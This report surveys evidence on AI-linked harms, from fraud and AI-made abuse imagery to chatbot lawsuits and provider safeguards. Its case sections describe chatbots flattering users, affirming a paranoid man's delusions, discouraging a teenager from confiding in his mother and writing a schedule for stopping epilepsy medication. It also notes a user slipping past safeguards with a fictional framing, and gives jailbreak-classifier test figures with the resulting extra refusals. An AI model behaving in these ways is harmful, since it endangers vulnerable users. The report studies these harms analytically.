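The FBI's internet crime report for 2025 counts more than 22,000 complaints linked to AI, with losses of about $893 million. The bureau received about a million complaints of all kinds that year, with losses of almost $21 billion, so those linked to AI made up roughly 2 per cent of complaints and 4 per cent of losses.

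The true share could be much higher, because the complaints come from victims. Someone who loses money to a well-written email cannot tell whether a chatbot wrote it, and a good enough imitation of a relative's voice may never arouse suspicion. Some complaints may also be wrongly counted as involving AI, since a victim who put money into a fake "AI trading system" may mention AI even if the fraudster used none. Europol's 2025 assessment of organised crime also warned that AI helps criminals automate fraud and write convincingly in many languages, but it drew on police intelligence rather than a count of cases.

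Total losses are little help in estimating AI's contribution. Losses reported to the FBI grew by 64 per cent in 2021 and 49 per cent in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT was released. They grew by 21, 33 and 26 per cent over the next three years. AI may well have increased losses in those three years, but the growth rates alone don't show it.

An experiment on scam emails suggests that AI could make fraud worse by reducing the labour involved, even without making individual fraudsters more persuasive. Heiding and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested emails on 101 volunteers. Twelve per cent of recipients clicked a link in an ordinary mass email, compared with 54 per cent for emails that human experts had tailored to each person and 54 per cent for emails that an AI system had researched and written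 by itself. The groups were small, and clicking a link is not the same as losing money. But the AI matched the experts with a fraction of the labour, so a fraudster can now tailor emails to thousands of people, when previously only a rich target was worth the effort.

Live impersonation is closer to a new ability. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were fakes of senior colleagues. Fraudsters have long impersonated bosses by email or telephone, but few could have imitated a colleague's face on video. One case can't show how common this has become, and this one is well known partly because it was so unusual.

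### Sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds sexual abuse images of children online and gets them removed. In 2025 it found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse, 14 per cent more than in 2024 (IWF, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). Of these, 3,440 were videos, up from 13 in 2024 (IWF, *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’*). In the first half of 2026 it found 6,310 AI-generated images, about 40 per cent more images than in all of 2025 (bdnews24.com, *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026).

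The last comparison exaggerates the growth because 2025 was a low year for still images. If the charity's counts are comparable, subtracting the videos leaves about 7,000 images in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025. The 2026 figure is partly a recovery, but it is also a real increase, since six more months at the same pace would bring the year's total to about 80 per cent above 2024.

IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* offers a possible reason for the dip. Open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025, and the charity's analysts had the impression that offenders were switching from still images to video. The charity cautions that its video total depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports. Its counts include only what a small team found, so the amount in circulation is certainly larger.

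Victims' own reports avoid part of that problem. In the first half of 2026, British children made 420 reports to a removal service about sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives these figures and notes that some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software. The increase may also be partly due to more children learning that the service exists.

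The American figures show why such statistics should be read with care. American technology companies report abuse material to a hotline run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC says the number of reports it linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, which looks like a more than twentyfold increase from 2024 to 2025.

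Most of the increase came from Amazon, which filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. None of Amazon's reports contained information that investigators could act on. Stanford CIS, a university centre for internet law, recounts Bloomberg's later discovery that Amazon had scanned the data it was collecting to train AI models and found copies of known photographs of real victims. None of the company's roughly 380,000 reports from the first half of the year concerned an AI-generated image.

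Without Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain, or about 2 per cent of all non-Amazon reports the hotline received in 2025, based on the overall total in NCMEC's *The work never stops*. Over 7,000 reports were about users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse images, and over 30,000 were about users who had tried to generate them from a file they uploaded. These two groups of reports are the ones that describe people misusing AI, and they are far smaller than the headline figure. They leave out people who run open-weight models at home.

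### The Grok episode

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs that others had posted. Grok often complied and posted the results as public replies, which the people pictured could also see.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. It based these figures on a sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images. The group had a long-running dispute with X, which had sued it in 2023, but the sample was large enough to make the overall scale credible. The estimate for children is less certain because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample. The researchers didn't examine users' requests, so the 3 million include pictures of invented people as well as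 altered photographs of real ones.

On 9 January, X limited the feature to paying subscribers, and a few days later announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Governments in several countries had opened investigations by then.

Tools for faking nude pictures had existed for years, but with Grok, users no longer had to find a disreputable website or install a model. They could also make the pictures in public, where others saw them and copied the idea. Many of these users may never have looked for a tool. The episode therefore suggests that how prominently a company offers a capability can matter as much as whether the capability exists.

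### Biological and chemical attacks

No confirmed biological or chemical attack has depended on AI, but this is only weak evidence that AI has not raised the risk, because such attacks were rare before AI. Suppose that without AI an attack on the scale of the Tokyo sarin attack or the American anthrax letters happens once every 15 years on average. The chance of seeing none in the four years since ChatGPT's release would be 77 per cent. If AI had tripled the rate, it would still be 45 per cent. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that the rate has not changed at about 63 per cent.

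Even that overstates how much has been learned. The most capable models are recent, and preparing an attack can take years, as it did for Aum Shinrikyo. If only the past year is relevant, the odds shift only slightly from even, to 53–47.

Attempted biological and chemical attacks are more common than successful ones, so tracking attempts would show sooner whether chatbots are helping attackers. A tally of chatbot records found in foiled plots, like the US Department of Justice's tally of internet instructions in bombings, would reveal more than a count of disasters, provided it also recorded what the plotters had learned elsewhere. Some people who carried out bombings and shootings had consulted chatbots, but amateurs could obtain those weapons long before AI.

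Because there are so few events to count, some researchers ask experts instead. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI specialists over three rounds in late 2025. The specialists could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. On average, they estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a very costly cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

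Saeri and colleagues stress that these numbers record what experts believe, not how often such things happen. There is also reason to suspect that they are too high. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks in the survey at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent. The risks overlap, which lowers that figure, but few people plan as if anything close to it were true.

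### New abilities, lower costs and gains for defenders

| Harm | Latest figure | Period | Main weakness | What AI seems to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (Japan) | 830 breach reports | 1–16 October 2026 | Does not record attackers' tools | Speed and low cost |
| Fraud (US) | Over 22,000 complaints, $893 million | 2025 | Relies on what victims noticed | Volume, plus live impersonation |
| Abuse images of children (IWF) | 6,310 AI-generated images | January–June 2026 | Depends on where analysts look | Realistic images without skill |
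| Sexualised images made by Grok | About 3 million | 11 days from 29 December 2025 | Estimate; includes invented people | Ease and a public audience |
| Biological and chemical attacks | None confirmed | Since November 2022 | Too rare to reveal a change | Unknown |

The clearest new ability AI gives offenders is to create fake sexual imagery of real people. Making a convincing video of a real person doing something they never did used to take expertise and money, but now almost anyone can do it. The victim is also harmed as soon as the imagery spreads, whereas a fraudster still has to persuade someone to pay.

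How much AI adds to a hacker's capability depends on the hacker's experience. The NCSC thought that AI agents gave a typical attacker no capability that was previously out of reach, yet it also described them as "an uplift in capability". These statements can both be true, because experienced criminals gain speed while beginners gain skills that experienced criminals already had. RAND's 2026 tests, in which agents solved every challenge from simple instructions, suggest that the gain for beginners could be large, but there is no public record of how many of this autumn's attackers were beginners.

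Faster and more numerous attacks can do as much damage as a new technique. Many organisations have survived with weak security because attackers didn't have time to test every possible way in. If an AI agent can test them all for a few dollars, a forgotten account that has gone ten years without a break-in is no longer safe, even against old methods.

Defenders have also benefited from the same technology. Martin quotes Horne as saying that major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. But the attacks the NCSC described exploited weaknesses that organisations could already have fixed.

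Attackers can also experiment more freely than defenders. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker loses little if an agent fails a hundred times, but a hospital may have to cancel operations if its defensive agent wrongly shuts down a working system. Martin reports that David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature.

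Fraud may be more evenly balanced. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to check whether something was a scam up to three times as often as others used it to run one. This does not show that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it assists, because OpenAI has an interest in the comparison and one fraudster can reach thousands of people, while each check protects one. People depicted in fake sexual images have gained least, because software that looks for copies of known pictures, like Amazon's, cannot recognise a newly made one.

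### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

Proof that an offender used AI rarely shows whether the victim would have been harmed without it. Suppose the police link 100 frauds to AI in a year. If 80 of the fraudsters would have deceived the same people with messages they wrote themselves, AI added 20 frauds, and the official figure is five times too high as a measure of AI's effect. Such figures can also be too low, because a hacker who learned from a chatbot last year may no longer need one, and this year's break-ins would not be counted.

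Without AI, a system hacked with its help would often have been attacked later by someone else, since old weaknesses tend to attract intruders eventually. In those cases, the AI-assisted attack left the owner less time to fix the weakness. The lost time matters only if the owner would have used it to make the repair, and people who write breach reports have no reason to record that.

X restricted the Grok feature on known dates, which offered an unusual chance to learn whether the restriction reduced the abuse or moved it to other tools. If most users stopped rather than switched, Grok had been causing harm that would not otherwise have occurred. Researchers studying Britain's gas supply could answer the same question about substitution because the authorities recorded every suicide, whatever the method. Nobody keeps such a register of faked sexual images, and researchers cannot tell from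 X's count alone where its users went.

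## Deaths, attacks and the lawsuits that followed

Families, survivors and American states are suing the makers of chatbots over suicides, killings and bad medical advice. These cases often include a log of what the user and the chatbot wrote to each other, which crime figures lack. The logs show that chatbots have agreed with a man's delusions about his mother and talked about suicide with a teenager for months. The logs can't show what either person would have done without a chatbot, and no trial verdict on that question had been reported by early December 2026.

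The seven cases below illustrate five routes to harm. Several fit more than one, so the table gives the main route for each.

| Case | System | People harmed | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida State University, April 2025 | ChatGPT | Two killed, several wounded | Information |
| Adam Raine, April 2025 | ChatGPT | The user, aged 16 | Encouragement or agreement |
| Sewell Setzer, February 2024 | Character.AI | The user, aged 14 | Encouragement or agreement |
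| Suzanne Adams, August 2025 | ChatGPT | The user and his mother | Reinforced delusion |
| Jonathan Gavalas, October 2025 | Gemini | The user, aged 36 | Reinforced delusion |
| Woman with epilepsy, February 2026 | ChatGPT | The user, aged 31 | Bad medical advice |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | ChatGPT | Eight killed, others injured | Warning sign not passed on |

### Information

In April 2025 a gunman killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba and wounded several others at Florida State University. Chat logs show that the accused man had asked ChatGPT about weapons and timing, and that it answered a practical question shortly before the shooting. Chabba's widow sued OpenAI in May 2026. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the accused man planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU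 Shooter's Crimes*.

He could probably have found most of the answers with a search engine, so ChatGPT may have added little to his ability to kill. The conversation as a whole is more of a problem for OpenAI, because a shop assistant who heard the same questions in the same order might have become suspicious and stopped serving him.

### Encouragement and agreement

Adam Raine, a Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September and soon confided in it about suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that it gave him information about methods, discouraged him from telling his mother and offered to draft a note to his family. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody acted. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that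 they argue OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, since it used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

OpenAI denies responsibility. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) quotes OpenAI's answer to the suit, in which the company wrote that ChatGPT had refused many of Adam's questions about self-harm and had directed him more than 100 times to crisis lines or people he trusted. OpenAI added that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that he had found information on a website and from another AI system. It argued that he had got past the safeguards by pretending to ask about a fictional character, and that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as the company had designed it to work.

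Both accounts can be true. A hundred referrals show that the system often detected the danger, and the parents complain that it continued the conversation anyway. The number of referrals doesn't show whether they had more effect than the replies around them. Outsiders can't judge this because OpenAI, which says the parents quoted the chats selectively, filed its own copy under seal.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are good evidence that ChatGPT did not create his wish to die, but much weaker evidence that it made no difference, because most people with suicidal thoughts never die by suicide. OpenAI's point about other sources of information has a similar limit, because a website could have given him the same facts but not advised him to keep his thoughts from his mother.

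Sewell Setzer, from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character on Character.AI, a companion service where people talk to invented personas. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became romantically attached to the chatbot and withdrew from the people around him. She also alleges that the chatbot urged him to come to it in their last exchange, although he had already mentioned suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words.

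That last message would have been an ordinary line of dialogue in a story. Garcia's case depends on the claims that her son was no longer treating the conversation as a story, and that the company had built a product for teenagers that couldn't detect when a user had stopped doing so. A filter for information about suicide methods would not have blocked the message.

### Reinforced delusions

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. He had posted many of his conversations with ChatGPT online. In these, the chatbot told him he was not insane and agreed with his suspicion that his mother had tried to poison him. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report that Adams's heirs are suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*.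 OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and described its efforts to help ChatGPT recognise distress.

Police reports had described Soelberg's drinking and suicide threats since 2018, several years before ChatGPT existed, so the chatbot did not cause all his troubles. It may have done more to shape his delusions. A paranoid person who lives with one relative can easily come to suspect that relative, and ChatGPT repeatedly agreed that the suspicion was reasonable. The published conversations are strong evidence of that agreement, but Soelberg chose what to post, and a full log might include replies in which the chatbot disagreed.

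Jonathan Gavalas of Florida died by suicide in October 2025 after long conversations with Google's Gemini. His father alleges that Gemini persuaded Gavalas that it was his conscious wife and that he had to free it while federal agents pursued him. He also alleges that these beliefs led his son to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport. Google responded that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times.

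If the father's account is right, the same delusion endangered both the user and strangers. A safeguard that screened only for suicidal language might have flagged Gavalas only after the danger to other people had begun. Google's reply resembles OpenAI's in the Raine case and has the same weakness, because telling a user that Gemini is an AI does little good if the user's delusion is about a conscious AI.

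### Bad medical advice

The woman with epilepsy died of a seizure in Seattle. She felt that her medicine was slowing her thinking and, according to her logs, asked ChatGPT about taking less. It encouraged her and drew up a schedule lasting several weeks, and by the end she was taking none. Her parents sued in October 2026, claiming that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, Law360 reports. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies barred people from using its services for tailored medical advice without a professional's involvement, so the company could argue, as it did about Adam Raine, that the user broke the rules.

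Of the seven cases, this one has the clearest link between the advice and the death. She had no reported wish to die, the advice was specific, and stopping anti-seizure medicine is a well-known cause of seizures. Some doubt remains because people with epilepsy can also die while taking their medicine. If ChatGPT had declined to write a schedule for stopping, she might have stopped anyway, or she might have asked her doctor.

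Advice can also do harm by reassuring someone who needs treatment. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit by a man who says ChatGPT gave him wrong medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He alleges that he put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. Such harm is harder to notice in chat logs because each reply may sound comforting and sensible.

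### A warning sign that nobody passed on

On 10 February 2026, eight people died in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the company had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police, and some thought the messages pointed to real violence. Managers decided not to tell the police because they saw no credible or imminent plan to cause serious physical harm. OpenAI later changed its rules on notifying the police.

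In April, families of seven people who were killed or injured sued, alleging negligence and a defective product. Thirty people who had been present, including students, teachers and a principal, filed their own suits on 2 September. They accuse OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

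This case depends less than the others on what ChatGPT wrote. The families mainly argue that people at OpenAI saw a warning and did not pass it on. Hindsight makes the decision not to report look easier than it was, because the public knows about one banned account whose owner became a killer and nothing about similar accounts whose owners did no harm. If one such account in 10,000 led to an attack, reporting them all would send the police 9,999 reports about people who would never attack anyone. But the police can compare a report with what they already know about a person, and OpenAI could not.

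### What a log can prove

A chat log proves what the chatbot wrote and when, and may also show whether the company's software flagged anything. It seldom shows how the user took a reply or what happened after the conversation ended.

The suit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, may test OpenAI's favoured argument, made in the Raine case, that the user already had suicidal thoughts. His father alleges that ChatGPT introduced bleak philosophical ideas unprompted and did not end the conversation when Mathias mentioned suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, states in a press release that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If so, OpenAI can't make that argument here. But teenagers hide distress from their parents, so the lack of a recorded problem is only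 moderate evidence that there was none.

Researchers could learn more by comparing chat logs than by studying them one at a time. They could match each user who died by suicide with several who had expressed similar thoughts and survived. If chatbots had agreed with hopeless statements much more often in the logs of those who died, that would support the families' account. If the logs looked alike, the chatbots' replies would probably have mattered less than the cases suggest. The study would need the companies' data and the consent of survivors and bereaved families.

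### Why counts are unreliable

The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how many people chatbots have harmed. Most deaths lead to no suit, but the Tumbler Ridge shooting alone led to at least 37. Calvert also describes law firms advertising for clients whose relatives were harmed, so the total partly depends on how many lawyers are looking for cases.

Databases of AI incidents, which mostly collect news reports, have similar problems. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether chatbots had become more dangerous to Americans who discussed suicide or self-harm with them. They counted a conversation as harm if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

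A search of one database, run by the OECD, returned eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. A second database listed two harms for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of that increase came from two entries, one on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot personas.

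Mengesha and colleagues then made their own estimate, separating the number of risky conversations from the share that went badly:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

According to these figures, chatbots became safer per conversation while the total number of bad responses grew, a pattern the researchers call "Mitigating". Allowing for uncertainty, they gave "Mitigating" a weight of 59 per cent. They gave 10 per cent to "Escalating", meaning the rate of harm was rising too, and the rest to "Unclassifiable".

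The distinction is useful, but the numbers are uncertain. The researchers had no count of the conversations, so they assumed that OpenAI's figure of 0.15 per cent of weekly users applied to every chatbot throughout both years. The threefold rise therefore reflects only the growth in users. The evidence of improvement comes from OpenAI's own tests of successive models on difficult conversations. Ordinary conversations probably go better, so 4 million is likely to be too high. Most of the users who received a bad response were presumably not harmed by it.

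Yearly totals can also hide a temporary problem, such as the few days in April 2025 when ChatGPT was unusually agreeable. The method works even worse for deliberate attacks. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose their activity and failed attempts go unreported.

### Where the lawsuits stand

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle the Setzer case and others brought by families in several states. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability. Google was a defendant because it had employed Character.AI's founders and later licensed the company's technology. The settlements may compensate the families, but they mean no jury will decide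 whether the chatbots contributed to the deaths.

Most of the private suits against OpenAI are in San Francisco. In February a California court put 12 of them under one judge, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. Coordination lets one judge rule on shared questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, but each family still has to prove what happened to its own relative.

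Other cases are in federal court, including the suits over Tumbler Ridge. Soelberg's estate and his mother's heirs sued OpenAI separately over the two deaths. In April Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the estate's federal case while state courts dealt with related claims, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. In the Florida State case, Chabba's widow told the court in October that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No ruling on OpenAI's request to dismiss that case had been reported by early December.

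Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight coordinated their suits and used long identical passages, but each filed in its own courts. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They also accuse the company of making its models flattering and humanlike to keep people using them, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

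The eight states rely mainly on consumer protection laws. A state can often win such a case by proving that a company misled the public, without proving that the product caused a particular death. The states also allege a public nuisance, according to *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026). They want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want OpenAI barred from developing self-improving AI unless it meets safety conditions, which goes far beyond what a bereaved family could expect to win.

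OpenAI points to its protections for teenagers. A spokesperson also said it wants to work with states on rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states have some reason to hope for a settlement, because in August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram after nearly every state made similar claims.

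### Product, service or speech

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs are applying familiar legal doctrines to a new situation. One is strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for injuries that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must also prove carelessness. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability.

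In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the Setzer suit proceed. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the passage in which she treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the "ideas or expressions" in it.

That distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but harder to apply to a chatbot that agrees with its users too readily, because that defect consists of what the chatbot writes. A family could call the training a faulty design, and the company could answer that the family is objecting to the chatbot's words.

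OpenAI could still face negligence claims if it won this argument. In 2023, a California judge handling suits against social media companies ruled that their platforms were not products but let negligence claims proceed.

The First Amendment could protect companies more completely. Calvert, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that it covers what chatbots write. Most claims would then fail unless the words met the test for incitement, which requires speech intended and likely to cause imminent lawless action. A chatbot has no intent in the usual sense, so almost nothing it wrote could meet that test. Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that early stage. Because the case settled, no appeals court will review her ruling, and other judges need not follow it.

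Full free-speech protection for chatbots' words would make it very hard to sue over even the worst conversation with a child. But without any protection, a government could forbid chatbots to criticise its policies, and users would lose information they had a right to receive.

### Suicide as an intervening cause

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a person's own free act, so they did not hold anyone else responsible for it. They made exceptions when the defendant had caused a mental state in which the person could not resist the impulse, or had custody of the person, as a hospital or prison does. Families suing chatbot makers therefore have to do more than show that the company was careless and that a death followed.

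A 1988 California case, *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, is likely to help OpenAI. The parents of a young man who died by suicide sued the pastors who had counselled him. The state's supreme court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no general duty to prevent a suicide, partly because such a duty might discourage people from offering help. The same worry applies to chatbots, since a company afraid of lawsuits might end every conversation about despair. But the parents in *Nally* accused the pastors of failing to get their son proper help, whereas the Raines allege that ChatGPT made things worse.

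A company whose chatbot causes harm might escape liability in most cases, because a civil plaintiff usually has to show that the harm more likely than not would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Suppose that certain conversations raise a vulnerable teenager's risk of suicide by half. Of every three suicides among vulnerable teenagers who had those conversations, the chatbot would have caused one, and two would have happened anyway. No family could win on that statistic alone unless the conversations more than doubled the risk. A chat log can provide the missing evidence if it shows that the user was wavering and that the chatbot argued against seeking help.

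Conversations can also count as assistance. The suits that Tech Justice Law announced in October include claims of deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide. In a 2014 case about a man who had urged strangers online to kill themselves, Minnesota's supreme court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide as a violation of free speech, but upheld the ban on assisting it. If other courts applied this distinction to chatbots, a company could face more legal risk for practical instructions than for months of agreement with a user's hopelessness, although the agreement may do more harm.

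### Foreseeability and duties to other people

A company is usually liable for negligence only if it could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. OpenAI can hardly argue that suicidal conversations are unforeseeable in general, since it estimated that more than a million users a week have them. It is harder to decide what OpenAI should have foreseen about a particular user. OpenAI says it could not have known in the Florida State case, but it would have more difficulty saying so about Tumbler Ridge, where its own employees discussed the danger.

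If liability depends on what a company noticed, companies have an incentive not to monitor conversations, because monitoring increases their legal risk. A court can avoid creating this incentive by asking what a reasonable provider would have noticed, but it would then have to decide how closely a provider should monitor its users.

American law generally imposes no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California decision about a patient who told his therapist he meant to kill a young woman and later killed her. The state's supreme court held that a therapist who learns of such a danger must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

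The comparison between a therapist and a chatbot is imperfect. A therapist knows the patient, is trained to judge threats and sees a limited number of people. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write fiction or joke about violence. A threat against a named person fits the *Tarasoff* rule much better than messages about gun violence with no identified target.

Adams's heirs may not need an exception of this kind, because California lets bystanders sue over defective products, but they would still have to prove that the defect led to her death. When Seeborg refused to pause the other case, he treated that question as separate from whether ChatGPT caused her son's suicide. His reasoning, quoted in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, was that the chatbot might have encouraged harm to others in one way and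 self-harm in another. A jury could therefore find OpenAI responsible for one death and not the other, even though the same conversations came before both.

### How courts treated publishers, websites and gun makers

Publishers have usually won lawsuits over harm from their books. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had relied on a mushroom guide and needed liver transplants after eating poisonous mushrooms. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But the court accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software might be a product too. A chatbot's medication schedule seems closer to a chart than to a book, since the user asked for something to follow.

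The main exception for books involved intent. After a killer used a manual for contract murder, the victims' families sued its publisher, Paladin Press, which conceded for the purposes of the case that it had meant to help criminals. An appeals court ruled in 1997 that the First Amendment did not bar the claim, and the publisher later settled. The federal law on bomb-making information, passed in 1999, applies a similar test of intent and knowledge. No AI company has made a concession like Paladin's, so the case is of little use to families suing AI companies.

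Since 1996 a federal law, Section 230, has given websites a protection that publishers lack, by preventing most suits that treat a website as the publisher of material someone else provided. A chatbot writes its own replies, so its maker has a weaker claim to that protection. Courts have also allowed some suits over a product's design. In 2021 an appeals court allowed parents to sue Snap over a feature that displayed a user's speed, because they blamed the feature for a fatal crash. Their claim concerned Snap's own design and not anything a user had posted.

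The Supreme Court has been reluctant to hold companies responsible for attacks by their customers. In 2023 it rejected a claim that Twitter had aided a terrorist attack by failing to keep Islamic State off its service, which was open to everyone. OpenAI could make the same argument about a shooter who used ChatGPT like any other customer, but the argument is weaker if the company had identified the account as dangerous.

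A federal law passed in 2005 blocks most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products, with an exception for companies that knowingly break laws on sales or marketing. Families of children and staff killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used that exception, arguing that the rifle's maker had marketed it in a way that broke Connecticut's consumer protection law. The state's supreme court let the claim proceed in 2019, and the families settled for $73 million in 2022. AI companies have no equivalent federal immunity. The nine states suing OpenAI also focus on what the company told the public, which may be easier to prove than the cause of any one death.

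## Provider safeguards and how well they work

A company that runs a chatbot online can step in at several points between a user's message and any harm. In tests published in 2026, general assistants almost always recommended outside help when a simulated user first mentioned suicide. Companion apps rarely did, and many assistants stopped recommending help once the user declined it. Safeguards against violence are harder to judge because providers publish few figures about them and almost none about the mistakes these safeguards make.

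### What happens to a risky message

The first safeguard is the model's training. Developers reward the model for good replies to people who say, for example, that they can't see a reason to go on, so it tends to respond with sympathy, ask whether the person is safe, suggest a crisis line and leave out anything about suicide methods. OpenAI used to train its models mainly to choose between answering and refusing. With GPT-5, in August 2025, it began training them to give as much help as they safely can. A model trained this way might answer a question about mixing two drugs with a clear warning and an offer of help, but no quantities.

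Training makes a good reply likely but doesn't guarantee it, so providers also use classifiers, small models that scan conversations for risk. One classifier can check the user's message, and another can check the answer and stop it partway through. A user who gets the main model to answer a forbidden question still has to get the answer past the second classifier.

In early 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers for questions about dangerous weapons on 10,000 prompts written to defeat the model's training. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points. On a service that handles a billion messages a day, that would mean 3.8 million extra refusals daily.

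Instead of blocking a response, a classifier can bring up a panel with a helpline number, as it does on Claude, or make later answers more careful. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that if a user's recent chats contained warning signs of violence, ChatGPT would be more cautious with information that people could misuse. Software can also pass a conversation to human reviewers. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that a small team reads conversations in which users seem to be planning to hurt others, and that the team can close accounts.

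ChatGPT's safeguards depend on who is in danger:

| Step | Possible suicide or self-harm | Possible violence against others |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | Sympathy, questions about safety, no details of methods | No practical help |
| Referral | Crisis line or a trusted person | Sometimes a source of help |
| Account | Usually stays open | OpenAI may pause or close it |
| Parent with a linked account | Alert if reviewers see acute distress | Alert if OpenAI closes the account |
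| Police | Not for adults, under the policy OpenAI described in 2025 | If reviewers see a serious enough threat |

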